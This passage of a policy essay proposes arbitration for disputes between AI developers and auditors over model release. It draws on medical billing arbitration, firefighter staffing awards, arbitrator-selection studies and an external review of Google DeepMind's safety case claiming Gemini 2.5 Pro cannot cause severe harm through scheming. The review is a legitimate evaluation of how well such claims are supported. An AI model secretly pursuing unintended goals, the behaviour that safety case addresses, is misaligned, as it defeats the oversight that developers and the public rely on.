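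The parties also disagree about the standard the arbitrator should apply. Insurers base their offers on the benchmark, while providers base theirs on past payments and on rates in other contracts. In 2021, the Department of Health and Human Services tried to give the benchmark priority, but a federal judge ruled that this conflicted with the statute. Hoadley and Watts see little sign that offers have moved toward the center after more than three years. Final-offer arbitration can bring offers closer together only if the parties have similar expectations of what an arbitrator will find reasonable.

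Finally, it costs providers little to file. Congress made the loser pay the arbitrator to discourage weak cases, but this does not deter a party that expects to win. If the arbitrator charges $600, each side pays a $15 administrative fee, and the provider wins 85% of the time, the provider can expect to pay $105 in fees and the insurer $525. Leaving aside the cost of preparing the case, the provider comes out ahead on average if winning would bring in an extra $124 or more.

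The government cut the $115 administrative fee in June 2026, nearly halving the provider's expected fees, which would have been $205 at the old rate. Other changes should help more. CMS's *Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Operations Final Rule* (2026) requires the parties to send their negotiation notices through a government portal and requires arbitrators to decide within five business days whether a dispute is eligible. A batch can now contain at most 50 services. None of these changes affects how arbitrators choose between the offers.

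Despite these faults, the system does end disputes. Hoadley and Watts report that the median time to an award fell from 96 days in the third quarter of 2024 to 25 in the last quarter of 2025, even as the caseload grew. Insurers also say that providers accept the first payment for 76% of eligible claims and the two sides agree on a price for another 18%, so only about 6% go to arbitration. If that is right, there can be millions of disputes and very high awards even when 94% of eligible claims are settled without arbitration.

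### A few large cases instead of millions of small ones

A scheme for AI deployment might handle a dozen disputes a year, so backlogs and batching would hardly matter. Neither side would care about a filing fee, because an award could decide months of a developer's revenue, whereas the average medical award in 2025 was under $7,000. Whether filing stops the release would matter much more. If an auditor could delay a model just by demanding arbitration, filing would again cost one side much less than the other, with far more at stake. The best protection would be a quick ruling on whether the objection is serious enough to proceed, made by someone whose pay doesn't depend on the answer.

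Mistakes would also be harder to absorb. An insurer and a large physician group have thousands of cases against each other, so errors in both directions partly cancel out. An AI developer might have one case in a year, and if the award allows a dangerous system to be deployed too early, a stricter award next time will not undo the harm.

Biased arbitrators would also be harder to detect in AI deployment disputes. Researchers could compare Island Peer Review Organization with Medical Evaluators of Texas because each had decided many cases. With a dozen disputes a year, nobody could tell an arbitrator who favors developers from one who happened to get the safer systems. Oversight would have to depend on published reasons, which the medical system does not provide.

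Arbitration over AI deployment would have no equivalent of the median in-network rate, at least at first. The parties would look to earlier awards and agreements instead, as medical providers look to past payments. A developer that accepted 12 weeks of restricted release for one model could expect auditors to cite that figure for the next, even if the two models had little in common. Mansell and Gallamore want Congress to stop medical arbitrators from considering past rates, but a similar ban would leave arbitrators of AI disputes with almost nothing to compare. A better rule would require a party that cites an earlier case to show that the systems and their risks are similar.

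Mansell and Gallamore prefer to abolish the arbitration and have insurers pay a set rate, which Hoadley and Watts also list as an option. This is reasonable for medical bills because millions of them cover the same few services, which a formula can price in advance. Deployment disputes vary too much for anyone to write such a formula today, so the case for using an arbitrator is stronger for them than for medical billing.

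## What changes when the dispute is about release and not about money

An award on wages or medical bills moves money between two parties, so if the award is wrong, one side gains what the other loses. An award on releasing an AI system can lead to injuries to people on neither side, and no later payment may be enough to compensate for them. Nobody appears to have tested the two award rules on this kind of decision. The closest published evidence comes from arbitrations over how many firefighters a city must keep on duty, where arbitrators rule on physical danger. The calculations in weeks and dollars below are derived from the running example using invented inputs and are not published findings.

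### A yes-or-no question leaves nothing to split

Suppose the developer wants to publish a model's weights and the auditor thinks it never should. Under conventional rules, the arbitrator can either allow release or forbid it. Final-offer rules, which require the arbitrator to adopt one side's proposal, leave the same two options, so the differences between the two rules disappear. There is no midpoint for the arbitrator to lean toward, and neither side can gain by exaggerating a number. Like a judge or a licensing agency, the arbitrator decides whether the evidence meets a standard.

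The burden of proof then matters more than the award rule. In Owen Sound, a city in Ontario, the firefighters' contract required five people on duty at all times. The city wanted four, because covering absences cost it up to $185,000 a year in overtime. *Staffing Success in the Fire Sector* (2020), by Hicks Morley, the law firm that represented the city, reports that the arbitrators placed "a heavy burden" on the side that wanted to change a long-standing term. The city met that burden, partly by showing that 24 comparable municipalities managed with four or fewer. The arbitrators called the change a "negligible additional risk" in a dangerous job.

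In a dispute over a new AI model, neither side has a long-standing term to defend, so whoever writes the procedure has to assign the burden of proof. If the auditor must prove that the model is dangerous, the developer wins whenever the evidence is inconclusive, which could be most cases with a new kind of system. If the developer must prove that it is safe, the auditor wins those cases.

A yes-or-no question also makes settlement difficult. An employer can buy a union's agreement on one point by paying more on another, but an auditor who took money to drop a safety objection would be taking a bribe, so the two sides need something other than money to trade.

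### Turning the question into a package

Breaking a release into parts can make a compromise possible. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week role-played trial in which a team acted for a fictional company that makes factory robots. The chief executive wanted to use a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. The team tried but failed to build a safety case, a structured argument that the system was safe enough, for general use across the company. It then limited the agent to the product development staff and added controls to catch bad code. It also replaced the decision to deploy with a smaller one, and was able to make a case for paying for more controls and evidence before deciding on deployment.

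The trial shows how narrowing the proposed use can make an impossible question manageable, but not that the narrower use was safe, since the team had little evidence that the new controls would work. It also shows why the choice of users matters. Google DeepMind had already published a safety case for the model, but it covered only severe harm from use inside Google. Reviewers took severe harm to mean more than $1 billion, while the fictional company could tolerate losses of $10 million.

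In the running example, the two sides might propose these packages:

| Term | Developer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Users during restricted release | 500 customers | 50 customers |
| Safeguards | Block 95% of known attacks | Block 99% |
| Monitoring | Monthly summary of misuse | Daily logs |
| Duration | 7 weeks | 17 weeks |
| Trigger for withdrawal | The developer's own judgment | Any confirmed serious misuse |

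A package lets each side give up what it values least. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) explains that many packages are equally good for the side receiving an offer, so the side making the offer can choose the one it likes best. If the auditor would be as content with 10 weeks and daily logs as with 17 weeks and monthly summaries, the developer can offer the logs and save seven weeks without leaving the auditor worse off. The Fable 5 dispute ended similarly, with stronger safeguards and early access exchanged for an end to the restrictions.

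### Terms that neither side should be able to trade

Some trades would be bad even if both sides wanted them. Suppose the developer accepts a limit of 50 customers on condition that the auditor gives up the misuse logs. If the award turns out to be wrong, nobody outside the company will find out. Access to the logs should therefore stay out of the bargaining. So should the withdrawal trigger, because it limits the damage from every other mistake in the package, and safeguards against the worst kinds of misuse, because the victims have no say in the trade. Numbers of customers and weeks are easier to trade once those terms are fixed.

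Some legislatures already set different arbitration rules for money than for other matters. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Compulsory Arbitration of Labor Disputes in Police and Fire Departments* (1969), arbitrators must adopt one side's last offer on each economic issue but decide the other issues on factors listed in the law. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan reads this as letting arbitrators "fashion" their own solution on the other issues. The Government of Canada's *Online News Act* (2023), which makes large internet platforms bargain with news publishers over payment, allows final-offer arbitration only for monetary disputes. But according to Gershenfeld's *Interest Arbitration*, a 1983 survey of American state laws, New Jersey's default procedure applied final offers to noneconomic matters too, one issue at a time.

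Michigan's division between economic and noneconomic issues would suit deployment disputes. The arbitrator could choose between the parties' final offers on commercial terms and write the safety terms freely. The duration of a restriction on release is hard to classify because it costs the developer money and also protects the public. Michigan prevents some disputes over classification by making the arbitrators' decision on it conclusive. For AI, it would be safer to treat duration as a safety term whenever the auditor links it to a specific unresolved danger.

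### When slightly too little protection is almost none

A wage that is 1% too low does about half as much damage as one that is 2% too low, but physical safety does not always scale this way. In Sudbury, Ontario, one fire station had two full-time firefighters on duty, and their union wanted four. According to IAFF's *Minimum of Four Fire Fighters Required for Health and Safety* (2020), the international union's account of the case, firefighters must enter a burning building in pairs, with two more outside ready to rescue them. A compromise of three would have given the union half the increase it wanted, but the crew would still have had to wait for a fourth firefighter before it could safely go in. After ten days of hearings, the arbitrators ordered four, which is also where Owen Sound's reduction stopped.

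A restricted release may also have a threshold. For example, the developer may need 10 weeks to fix a flaw that would let users plan an attack. General release after 9 weeks would then expose the public to the same flaw as release after one week, though for less time.

In the running example, the two sides' best final offers are 7 and 17 weeks, so an arbitrator who thinks 10 are needed must order 7. About 39% of the arbitrators in the pool prefer something between 7 and 12 weeks. They would order 7 while believing that more are needed, falling short of their own judgment by 2.8 weeks on average. Another 39% would order 17 while believing that fewer would do. Ordering too few weeks is the more serious error because it may lead to an attack, while ordering too many delays release.

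### Rejecting offers, setting a floor or freeing the arbitrator

Some final-offer laws let arbitrators avoid choosing between two bad offers. Canada's news law is one, and AustLII's *Competition and Consumer Act 2010* (2010) contains the Australian rule for the same kind of dispute. New York State Senate's *Dispute resolution for surprise bills* (2022) covers medical bills.

| Law | When the arbitrator can refuse | What happens next |
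|---|---|---|
| Canada | An offer would seriously harm the supply of news, among other grounds | The other offer wins. If both fail, the panel gives reasons and invites new ones |
| Australia | Both offers would seriously harm news provision or consumers | The panel adjusts the more reasonable offer |
| New York | Both figures are "unreasonable extremes" | The arbitrator can send the parties back to negotiate for up to ten business days |

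None of these rules would reliably produce 10 weeks. If the arbitrator finds 7 weeks unsafe and 17 weeks merely too long, only one offer is defective. The Canadian rule would then require 17 weeks. The Australian panel could not adjust either offer, and the New York arbitrator could not call both offers extreme.

Canadian legislators discussed a version of this problem in a committee exchange recorded by openparliament.ca. One speaker worried that Facebook might offer a large sum with conditions attached, and another replied that the panel would reject such an offer and take the other side's. That works if the other side's offer is acceptable. But if an unsafe offer loses automatically, the auditor has less reason to moderate its own demand, because it would win whenever the arbitrator found the developer's period too short, however long a period the auditor had asked for. The arbitrator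 would therefore need the power to dismiss offers that cause needless delay as well as offers that are unsafe.

Combined arbitration, the hybrid proposed in *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration*, does not help either. It lets the arbitrator impose the award they prefer only when that award lies outside the two offers, and 10 weeks lies between them. Gershenfeld reports a simpler approach in Eugene, Oregon, where each side could submit two complete packages, giving the arbitrator four to choose from. A developer could solve the problem by submitting both 7 and 10 weeks, but the rule would not require it to.

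A safety floor set before the hearing would rule out the worst awards. Suppose a regulator requires at least 10 weeks of restricted release for every system of this type. The developer will offer exactly 10 weeks, and the auditor's best demand will rise slightly, to 17.4 weeks. The developer will win about two-thirds of the time, and the average award will rise from 12 weeks to 12.5. About 35% of arbitrators would still order less than they think necessary, but the shortfall would be at most 3.7 weeks, compared with 5 weeks without the floor.

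A floor also addresses the Internet Society Canada Chapter's (2023) complaint that the news law asked arbitrators to weigh public-interest factors that belong with a regulator. The regulator would set the minimum, and the arbitrator would decide only how much to add. But the regulator has to know how long the minimum should be. If it sets 10 weeks for a whole class of systems, it delays the harmless ones, and a new danger may still need 14 weeks.

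The most direct remedy is conventional arbitration, which lets an arbitrator who thinks 10 weeks are needed order 10. Sealing the offers would keep them from pulling the award below the threshold, so conventional arbitration with sealed offers looks like the better rule when someone's safety depends on the terms.

### Weighing early release against late release

Even a free arbitrator needs a way to choose the number. A simple rule compares expected losses. Extending the restricted release is worthwhile if:

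fall in the probability of harm × cost of the harm > extra weeks × weekly cost of withholding the system

The harm from withholding an AI system includes the work that customers cannot do and, for a cybersecurity model, the flaws that defenders do not find in time. Sales that the developer loses to a competitor add much less to the harm, because most of that money goes to the competitor instead of being lost altogether.

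Suppose withholding the system costs $20 million a week, and testers estimate the chance of serious harm after each period. The last two columns give total expected losses in millions of dollars, for harms costing $2 billion and $5 billion.

| Restricted release | Chance of serious harm | Total if harm costs $2 billion | Total if harm costs $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 6% | 260 | 440 |
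| 10 weeks | 1% | 220 | 250 |
| 17 weeks | 0.8% | 356 | 380 |

The first total, for example, is 6% of $2 billion, or $120 million, plus seven weeks at $20 million each. Ten weeks is best in both columns. An arbitrator who thought only about safety would order 17 weeks, which lowers the risk by another 0.2 percentage points but costs $140 million more in withheld benefits.

If the arbitrator must choose between 7 and 17 weeks, 7 is better when the possible harm is below about $3.8 billion, and 17 is better when it is above that. Picking the offer closer to 10 weeks, which is 7, therefore gives the wrong result when the possible harm is above that threshold.

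Instructing final-offer arbitrators to treat the two errors unequally would change what the parties propose. Suppose every arbitrator counts a week too few as k times as bad as a week too many. With d for the developer's offer and a for the auditor's, the developer wins if the arbitrator prefers less than:

(a + k × d) / (1 + k)

When k is 1, this is the midpoint. Repeating the calculation that produced 7 and 17 shows that the developer should win k/(1 + k) of the cases. With k = 3, the developer offers 11.6 weeks, faces a demand for 24.1, and wins three times out of four. The share of arbitrators who order less than they think necessary falls from 39% to 29%, and none falls short by more than about 3 weeks. But an arbitrator who believes the right delay is 15 weeks now has to order 24, and the average award rises from 12 to 14.7 weeks. Final-offer arbitration can therefore be made more cautious,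 but some of the delays become very long.

In practice, nobody will know that the chance of harm is 6%. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) is about AI systems that judge people, such as job applicants, but its test for uncertain evidence also works here. The test is whether an action is justified across the whole range of values the evidence supports. Extending the release from 7 weeks to 10 costs $60 million, which is worth paying to prevent a $5 billion harm if the risk falls by more than 1.2 percentage points. If experts' estimates of the fall range from 2 to 10 points, the arbitrator can order the extension without deciding who is right. If the estimates start at half a point, the extension is justified under some of them but not others. When a justification falls short, the paper suggests asking for more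 evidence or permitting a narrower use, and either would be a sensible order here.

### A release that nobody can undo

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If Anthropic had published the weights, neither the company nor the government could have withdrawn the models, because anyone with a copy could have kept using them.

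Whether a release can be reversed affects the expected loss, even when the risk of a dangerous ability is the same. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having an unnoticed dangerous ability, which ten weeks of restricted use would reveal. Waiting those ten weeks would cost $200 million, and attackers who fully exploited the ability would cause $5 billion in harm. If the model is hosted and its developer would notice and withdraw it after a tenth of that harm, or $500 million, the expected loss from immediate general release is $50 million, far less than the cost of waiting. Published weights cannot be withdrawn, so their expected loss is $500 million and waiting is better. An arbitrator could reasonably approve hosted access now and postpone publication of the weights.

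Barrett and colleagues make a general argument, which they did not test, that when people can foresee only the next step, they may need to be able to recover if that step proves a mistake. This supports releasing an AI system in stages, with the irreversible stages last.

Reversibility does not justify withholding weights indefinitely. Published weights let outsiders study a model, adapt it and keep it running after the developer loses interest, and if equally capable weights are already public, releasing another set adds little danger. Some effects of waiting are also permanent. For example, a defensive model released in week ten does not help a hospital whose systems were attacked in week eight.

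### Settlements at other people's expense

Research on wages and billing usually treats a settlement as a success, because the people who will live with the terms have agreed to them. In a deployment dispute, some of the people affected have no part in the settlement. In the example with a possible harm of $2 billion, shortening the restricted release from 10 weeks to 7 saves the developer and its customers $60 million but adds $100 million to the expected harm. If that harm would fall on third parties, the developer gains from the deal, the auditor avoids a hearing, and society is $40 million worse off. A high settlement rate could therefore mean either that the parties are cooperating well or that both are ignoring harm to third parties.

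An arbitrator may also ignore the people whom an AI model might harm. In a dispute over firefighter staffing in Owen Sound, Ontario, the arbitrators considered only the safety of firefighters. Whether residents would be less safe "was not before the Board," according to Hicks Morley, because Ontario law lets each municipality set its own level of fire service. The elected council had considered the new staffing level three times and approved it unanimously each time, and residents who disliked the result could vote against the councillors. People whom an AI model might harm have no such elected body overseeing the developer, and many live in other countries.

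One remedy is to give affected people standing, the right to take part in the case. Mukundan and colleagues argue that people judged by an AI system need a real opportunity to challenge its conclusions and present evidence. Standing works best when the affected people are easy to identify. A dispute over a hiring system, for example, could include representatives of job applicants. It is harder to include the future victims of a cyberattack, because they do not yet know they will be victims.

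A public advocate could speak for people affected by AI. Florida has an Office of Public Counsel, which represents customers when utilities seek to raise prices. But the other parties can go around an advocate. In August 2025, Florida Power & Light agreed on a rate increase with many businesses and groups, over the office's objections. *Public counsel, groups opposing Florida rate hike settlement file their own deal* (Ritchie, 2025) reports that the office and its allies filed a rival settlement that would have cut the company's $2.5 billion request by nearly half. The company rejected it, and the chairman of the state's utility regulator then refused to consider it, according to WUWF's *'Counter proposal' nixed in FPL rate case* (2025). An advocate for people affected by AI would need the right to have the arbitrator rule on its objections, not just permission to file them.

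The third option is to require a neutral body to approve any settlement. In the United States, the Tunney Act requires this when the Justice Department settles an antitrust case: a judge must find that the settlement is in the public interest. *The Death of the Tunney Act* (2018) argues that case law from the federal appeals court in Washington has made this review a formality by requiring judges there to approve almost every settlement. It adds that merging companies often complete their merger before the hearing. Approval would also be a formality in an AI case if the developer could publish the weights first. Any settlement that allows an irreversible step should therefore take effect only after approval.

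The scope of review also needs to be clear. In *United States of America v. Len Blavatnik*, the government argued that the Tunney Act did not cover a settlement that required only a payment of $656,000. Exempting payment-only settlements would make sense for AI too if a developer and an auditor were arguing about fees, but not if the settlement also shortened a restricted release.

### Delay and obstruction

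Every added participant creates another chance to delay a release. The Tunney bill as introduced in the U.S. Senate (1973) required the government to publish a proposed settlement at least 60 days before it took effect, which is longer than the whole restricted release the developer proposes. A competitor could also pose as an affected party, or pay for someone else's objection, to gain a few weeks in the market.

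Much of this delay is avoidable. The comment period could run during the restricted release, when the system is already in use, and the reviewer could have a fixed deadline. The arbitrator could also dismiss weak objections early. Canada's news law lets the regulator summarily dismiss complaints that are "frivolous, vexatious or not made in good faith." It also lets arbitrators ask the broadcasting regulator and the competition commissioner for submissions, which brings in a public view without adding another party. For deployment disputes, a single advocate with a short deadline would cause less delay than open standing. Individuals could take part when the system makes decisions about them personally.

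If a developer can release a system while the case is pending, however, the people at risk need a quick decision more than the developer does. A decision can take years. In 2014, Lockport, New York, cut its minimum fire crew from nine to six. Firehouse's *Arbitrator* (2019) reports that five years later an arbitrator found the smaller crews unsafe and ordered the city to restore the old minimum.

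## Who is competent to decide, and who chooses and pays them

A quick decision protects people only if the arbitrator understands the evidence. In a deployment dispute, much of that evidence will be in the developer's safety case, and outsiders have seldom reviewed a safety case in detail. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes one such review, in which six people spent three months on the safety case Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

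### Six reviewers and one safety case

DeepMind argued that the model lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers never intended. The reviewers came from City St George's, University of London, and two groups that work on AI risk, Arcadia Impact and SaferAI. Together they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, although some had never worked on a safety case. Each worked about a day a week, and the group spent roughly four person-months in total. They worked from published documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

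The reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that nobody would just adopt a colleague's opinion. They then divided up the tasks of checking the logic, reading the cited studies, weighing the test results and listing ways the model could cause harm. They also wrote three arguments against relying on the case. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that confirms it.

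The reviewers found some basic gaps. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to set their own threshold of $1 billion or 100 deaths. The case covered "internal deployment" but didn't make clear whether that meant within DeepMind or across Google, which has 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't tell which tools and safeguards counted as part of the system, or whether anyone had used the case to decide on deployment. They also questioned the premise that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm. In 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without any deception.

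The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

Some of the missing material may exist inside the company, and people who look for faults usually find some. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and said the gaps were typical of the field. Even with limited time and no confidential documents, they found problems that would matter to anyone deciding whether to deploy the model.

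The reviewers mainly recommend that developers state which decision a safety case supports, define the harm, describe the system and its users, and say when the case expires. Reviewers should analyze the risks themselves before reading the developer's analysis. These reviewers say that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before doing more work. An arbitrator should be able to do the same, so that the parties don't spend a hearing arguing over undefined terms.

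Such a review can take too long. DeepMind expected its argument to hold for the model's immediate successors for only four months, and the review took three. In the running example, the typical arbitrator would order 12 weeks of restricted release, so a review this slow would outlast the restriction. Six people working full time could do the same hours of work in about 13 working days if the developer answered questions promptly.

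### What an arbitrator could decide on such evidence

An arbitrator could use this review to decide whether the safety case was complete and which of its narrower claims the tests supported, but not to work out the probability of severe harm. Two of the reviewers tried a formal method that compares how likely the test results would be if a claim were true versus false. They published no figures, because the inputs were too subjective and the tests overlapped. The comparison of expected losses in the previous section used risks of 6% after 7 weeks and 1% after 10, which nobody could have derived from this review.

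With evidence this inconclusive, the burden of proof would decide a yes-or-no dispute. A more useful order would let named teams use the model for four months under specified oversight while the company supplied the missing analysis.

Technical skill also does not qualify someone to decide how much harm is acceptable. DeepMind has written that society should decide which harms count as severe, and an engineer on a panel has no more authority to decide that than the company does. A legislature or regulator could set a threshold in advance. Without one, the arbitrator has to judge how much risk is acceptable and should say so in the award.

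### Whether experience makes arbitrators better

Parties generally want an experienced arbitrator, but there is little evidence that experience changes awards. Thornton and Zirkel, in *The predictability of grievance arbitration awards*, started from studies of workplace grievances in which awards did not vary appreciably with the arbitrator's experience. They asked why unions and employers still preferred experienced arbitrators, and examined whether the parties saw newcomers as unpredictable.

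*Beyond Repeat Players* analyzes every employment award in the American securities industry's arbitration system from its start through 2008. It compares experienced participants with inexperienced ones, and separately examines how individual participants' results changed as they gained experience. More experienced employers, lawyers and arbitrators got different results from less experienced ones, but gaining experience made no significant difference to a participant's results, except in civil rights cases. This suggests that the differences partly reflect who stays in the system, and that participants may learn less from practice than people assume.

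Other researchers have given arbitrators problems designed to reveal common reasoning errors. *Are Arbitrators Human?* (Helm, Wistrich and Rachlinski, 2016) tested elite commercial arbitrators, who did about as well as judges and made three of the same kinds of mistake, according to Indisputably's *Article Asks Whether Arbitrators are Human*. Franck, van Aaken and colleagues ran similar experiments with international arbitrators in *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind*. The arbitrators often relied on intuition instead of careful deliberation, but Franck and colleagues judged them at least as good as the judges in earlier research.

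An arbitrator's usual line of work may matter more than years of service. In *Decision Making in Employment and Labor Arbitration*, Bingham and Mesch (2000) gave the same kind of dismissal case to three groups of arbitrators and a group of students, varying the standard for discipline and the worker's sex. Arbitrators who normally handled cases without a union reinstated workers significantly less often. The experiment cannot show which group was right, because dismissal cases have no established correct answer.

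None of these studies tested technical knowledge, which a deployment dispute would demand most. In the DeepMind review, the members with more experience of AI, testing and safety work spotted more of the problems on first reading. That is an informal observation about six people, but it fits common sense. A scheme for AI disputes should therefore require that someone on the panel has assessed complex systems before, and give less weight to how many awards each member has written.

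### The FDA's panels and the science court

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs and medical devices, so its disputes are more like disputes over AI deployment than wage cases are. A drug company that disagrees with the agency's reviewers can appeal to more senior officials, who aim to respond within 30 days and may consult an outside advisory committee. Since 1997, federal law has required the FDA to have a procedure for scientific advisers to review such disputes. For devices, the agency created a standing dispute resolution panel. Review by the panel is not arbitration, because its advice does not bind the agency.

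The FDA has convened the device dispute panel only a few times. An early case concerned Intergel, a gel meant to prevent internal scarring after pelvic surgery. An advisory panel recommended against approval in 2000. The manufacturer appealed, the dispute panel recommended approval in September 2001, and the FDA approved the gel two months later. In March 2003, the seller withdrew it worldwide after reports of pain and other reactions. The case shows why an award on safety should require monitoring afterward. One case isn't enough to conclude that the dispute panel was less accurate than the advisory panel, and its recommendation may have been reasonable on the evidence it had.

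Experience with drugs and medical devices would not automatically carry over to AI. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the FDA has struggled to assess medical devices that use AI and has largely deferred to companies' own tests on limited past data. The US standards agency NIST regularly tested facial recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them after outside researchers published an audit, and then found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white people. A panel of only officials and established specialists could overlook a risk in the same way.

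In 1967, the American physicist and engineer Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more formal institution, later known as the science court. Experts for each side would present evidence and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists from neighboring fields, who would understand the methods but have no stake in the result. The panel would publish findings of fact and leave policy to elected officials. A presidential advisory group recommended a trial of the idea in 1976, but no permanent court followed. Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, suggested using one for a bitter dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the two sides never agreed on the terms.

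Critics doubted that anyone could separate the facts from the policy. Deciding whether the evidence of danger is strong enough requires deciding whether a false alarm is worse than a missed hazard. They also feared that advocates would exaggerate their disagreements in order to win, and that an official verdict would make uncertain science look settled.

These objections are serious if technical experts decide a whole deployment dispute, but less so if they answer narrow questions and the arbitrator openly decides what level of risk to accept. Giving the experts' findings a short expiry date would help with the last objection, and findings about an AI system go out of date quickly anyway.

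### Letting the parties strike names

Most arbitration schemes give the parties some control over who decides. In *An Analysis of the Selection of Arbitrators*, Bloom and Cavanagh (1986) studied how unions and employers ranked arbitrators. Both sides preferred lawyers, experienced arbitrators and people who seemed to have favored their own side before. According to Bloom and Cavanagh, the three most common selection methods are rank-and-veto lists, alternate striking (the parties take turns removing names) and a rotating panel. At the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a case manager typically sends the parties a list, and each side strikes the names it rejects and ranks the rest.

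In the version New Jersey used for public employees, each side received the same seven names, struck three and ranked the other four. This always left at least one name that neither side had struck. If there were several, the person with the best combined ranking got the job.

Suppose the seven people on the list in the running example would order 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 weeks. The average is 12 and the standard deviation is 4, as in the full pool. The developer strikes the three strictest and the auditor strikes the three most lenient, leaving the one who would order 12 weeks. An arbitrator known for extreme awards will rarely get work, so arbitrators who want more work have a reason to stay near the middle. Ashenfelter argued in *Arbitrator Behavior* that this process should eventually make arbitrators "statistically exchangeable", meaning that the parties could swap one for another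 without changing the awards they should expect.

However, both parties may want someone quick, competent and inexpensive, and these shared preferences let them use their strikes strategically. If the developer and the auditor both consider one candidate incompetent, each may save its strikes for other people and leave the other side to remove that candidate, so in the worst case neither does.

In *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight tested how often such maneuvers go wrong. In their experiment, 158 New York University students chose among five options worth between nothing and $1, with different values for each player. Some used the rank-and-veto procedure, striking two options each. Others used a new procedure, shortlisting, in which one player picks three of the five options and the other chooses from those three. The table shows how often both players liked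 some other option better than the result, or one player got less than their middle choice.

| The players' preferences | Rank and veto | Shortlisting |
|---|---|---|
| Completely opposed | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed only on the top two options | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed at the top, with an obvious compromise | 12% | 11% |
| A mixture of shared and opposed preferences | 21% | 10% |

Only 26% to 50% of the players using rank and veto struck and ranked the options honestly, depending on the preferences. Bloom and Cavanagh had found no sign of strategic ranking in New Jersey, but their test assumed that even a strategic party ranks its true favorite first. De Clippel and colleagues showed that this assumption often fails, because a party gains little by ranking first someone the other side will strike. In later New Jersey records, they also found 249 instances in which an employer ranked the same two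 arbitrators in two cases without either being chosen in the meantime. The employer reversed the order in about a third of them.

Shortlisting did better with three of the four sets of preferences and about equally well with the fourth. It would be easy to try in AI disputes, where both sides should want a competent panel. But the players in the experiment knew exactly how much every option was worth to both players.

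### When only one side knows the arbitrators

Striking names produces a moderate arbitrator only if both sides can tell who is moderate. In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025) studied what happens when they can't, using about 5,000 disputes between American investors and their financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. FINRA, the industry's regulator, generates a random list of arbitrators for each case, and both sides strike names from it. For many cases the researchers had the full list, so they could compare the arbitrators chosen with the others on it.

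Arbitrators differed a great deal in how much they awarded. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less in a typical case. Industry-friendly arbitrators were also 50% more likely to be chosen than consumer-friendly ones, because firms were better than investors at striking the names of arbitrators they disliked. Some firms keep private rankings to help them do this. Firms' advantage grew with experience and shrank when the investor hired a lawyer who specialized in arbitration.

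The same list of seven shows the effect, measured in weeks. Suppose the developer knows how strict each person is and the auditor has no idea. The developer strikes the three strictest, and the auditor strikes three at random.

| How the parties choose from the list | Weeks the chosen arbitrator prefers |
|---|---|
| Both sides know the arbitrators | 12 |
| Only the developer knows them | 6 to 12, averaging 9 or less |
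| Someone draws a name at random | 6 to 18, averaging 12 |

Shortlisting would not protect the auditor either. If the developer shortlists the four most lenient people and the auditor picks one blindly, the average is again 9 weeks. If the auditor draws up the shortlist and the developer picks from it, the average falls to about 7 weeks.

Egan and colleagues also modeled how arbitrators respond. Arbitrators are paid only if chosen, and only the firms notice how they decide, so all of them have a reason to favor the industry. In the model, choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by $60,000. About 60% of that difference is due to the firms' skill at striking names, and 40% to the whole pool's shift toward the industry. Even a well-informed investor cannot avoid the second effect, because the pool has already shifted before the investor chooses.

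In the same model, some popular remedies backfire. Doubling arbitrators' pay would cut the average award by $45,000, because being chosen would be worth more. Giving each side more strikes would also hurt uninformed investors. These dollar figures are estimates from a model fitted to the data, so they are less certain than the finding about who gets chosen.

In an AI dispute, a large developer and a national regulator would appear often and could learn about the arbitrators. A small auditor, or a group representing people harmed by a system, would be in a position more like that of the investors. Publishing each arbitrator's past awards would narrow this gap in knowledge. With only a dozen disputes a year, though, most arbitrators would have short records, so private knowledge of their views would still be valuable, and a developer that has worked alongside many of them would have more of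 it.

### A small pool with ties to developers

People who understand advanced AI systems have often worked for the companies that build them. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expects private oversight bodies to need some of these people and acknowledges that they may have a financial stake in a developer. Ball suggests requiring them to sell such holdings, barring anyone who recently worked in the industry from the governing board, and limiting the share of staff with an industry background.

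*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period for people moving between audit work and industry in either direction. For arbitrators, the waiting period after an appointment may matter more than the one before it. A job at a leading developer could be worth far more than any arbitration fee, so an arbitrator who hopes for such a job has a reason to be lenient even if the developer has no say in future appointments.

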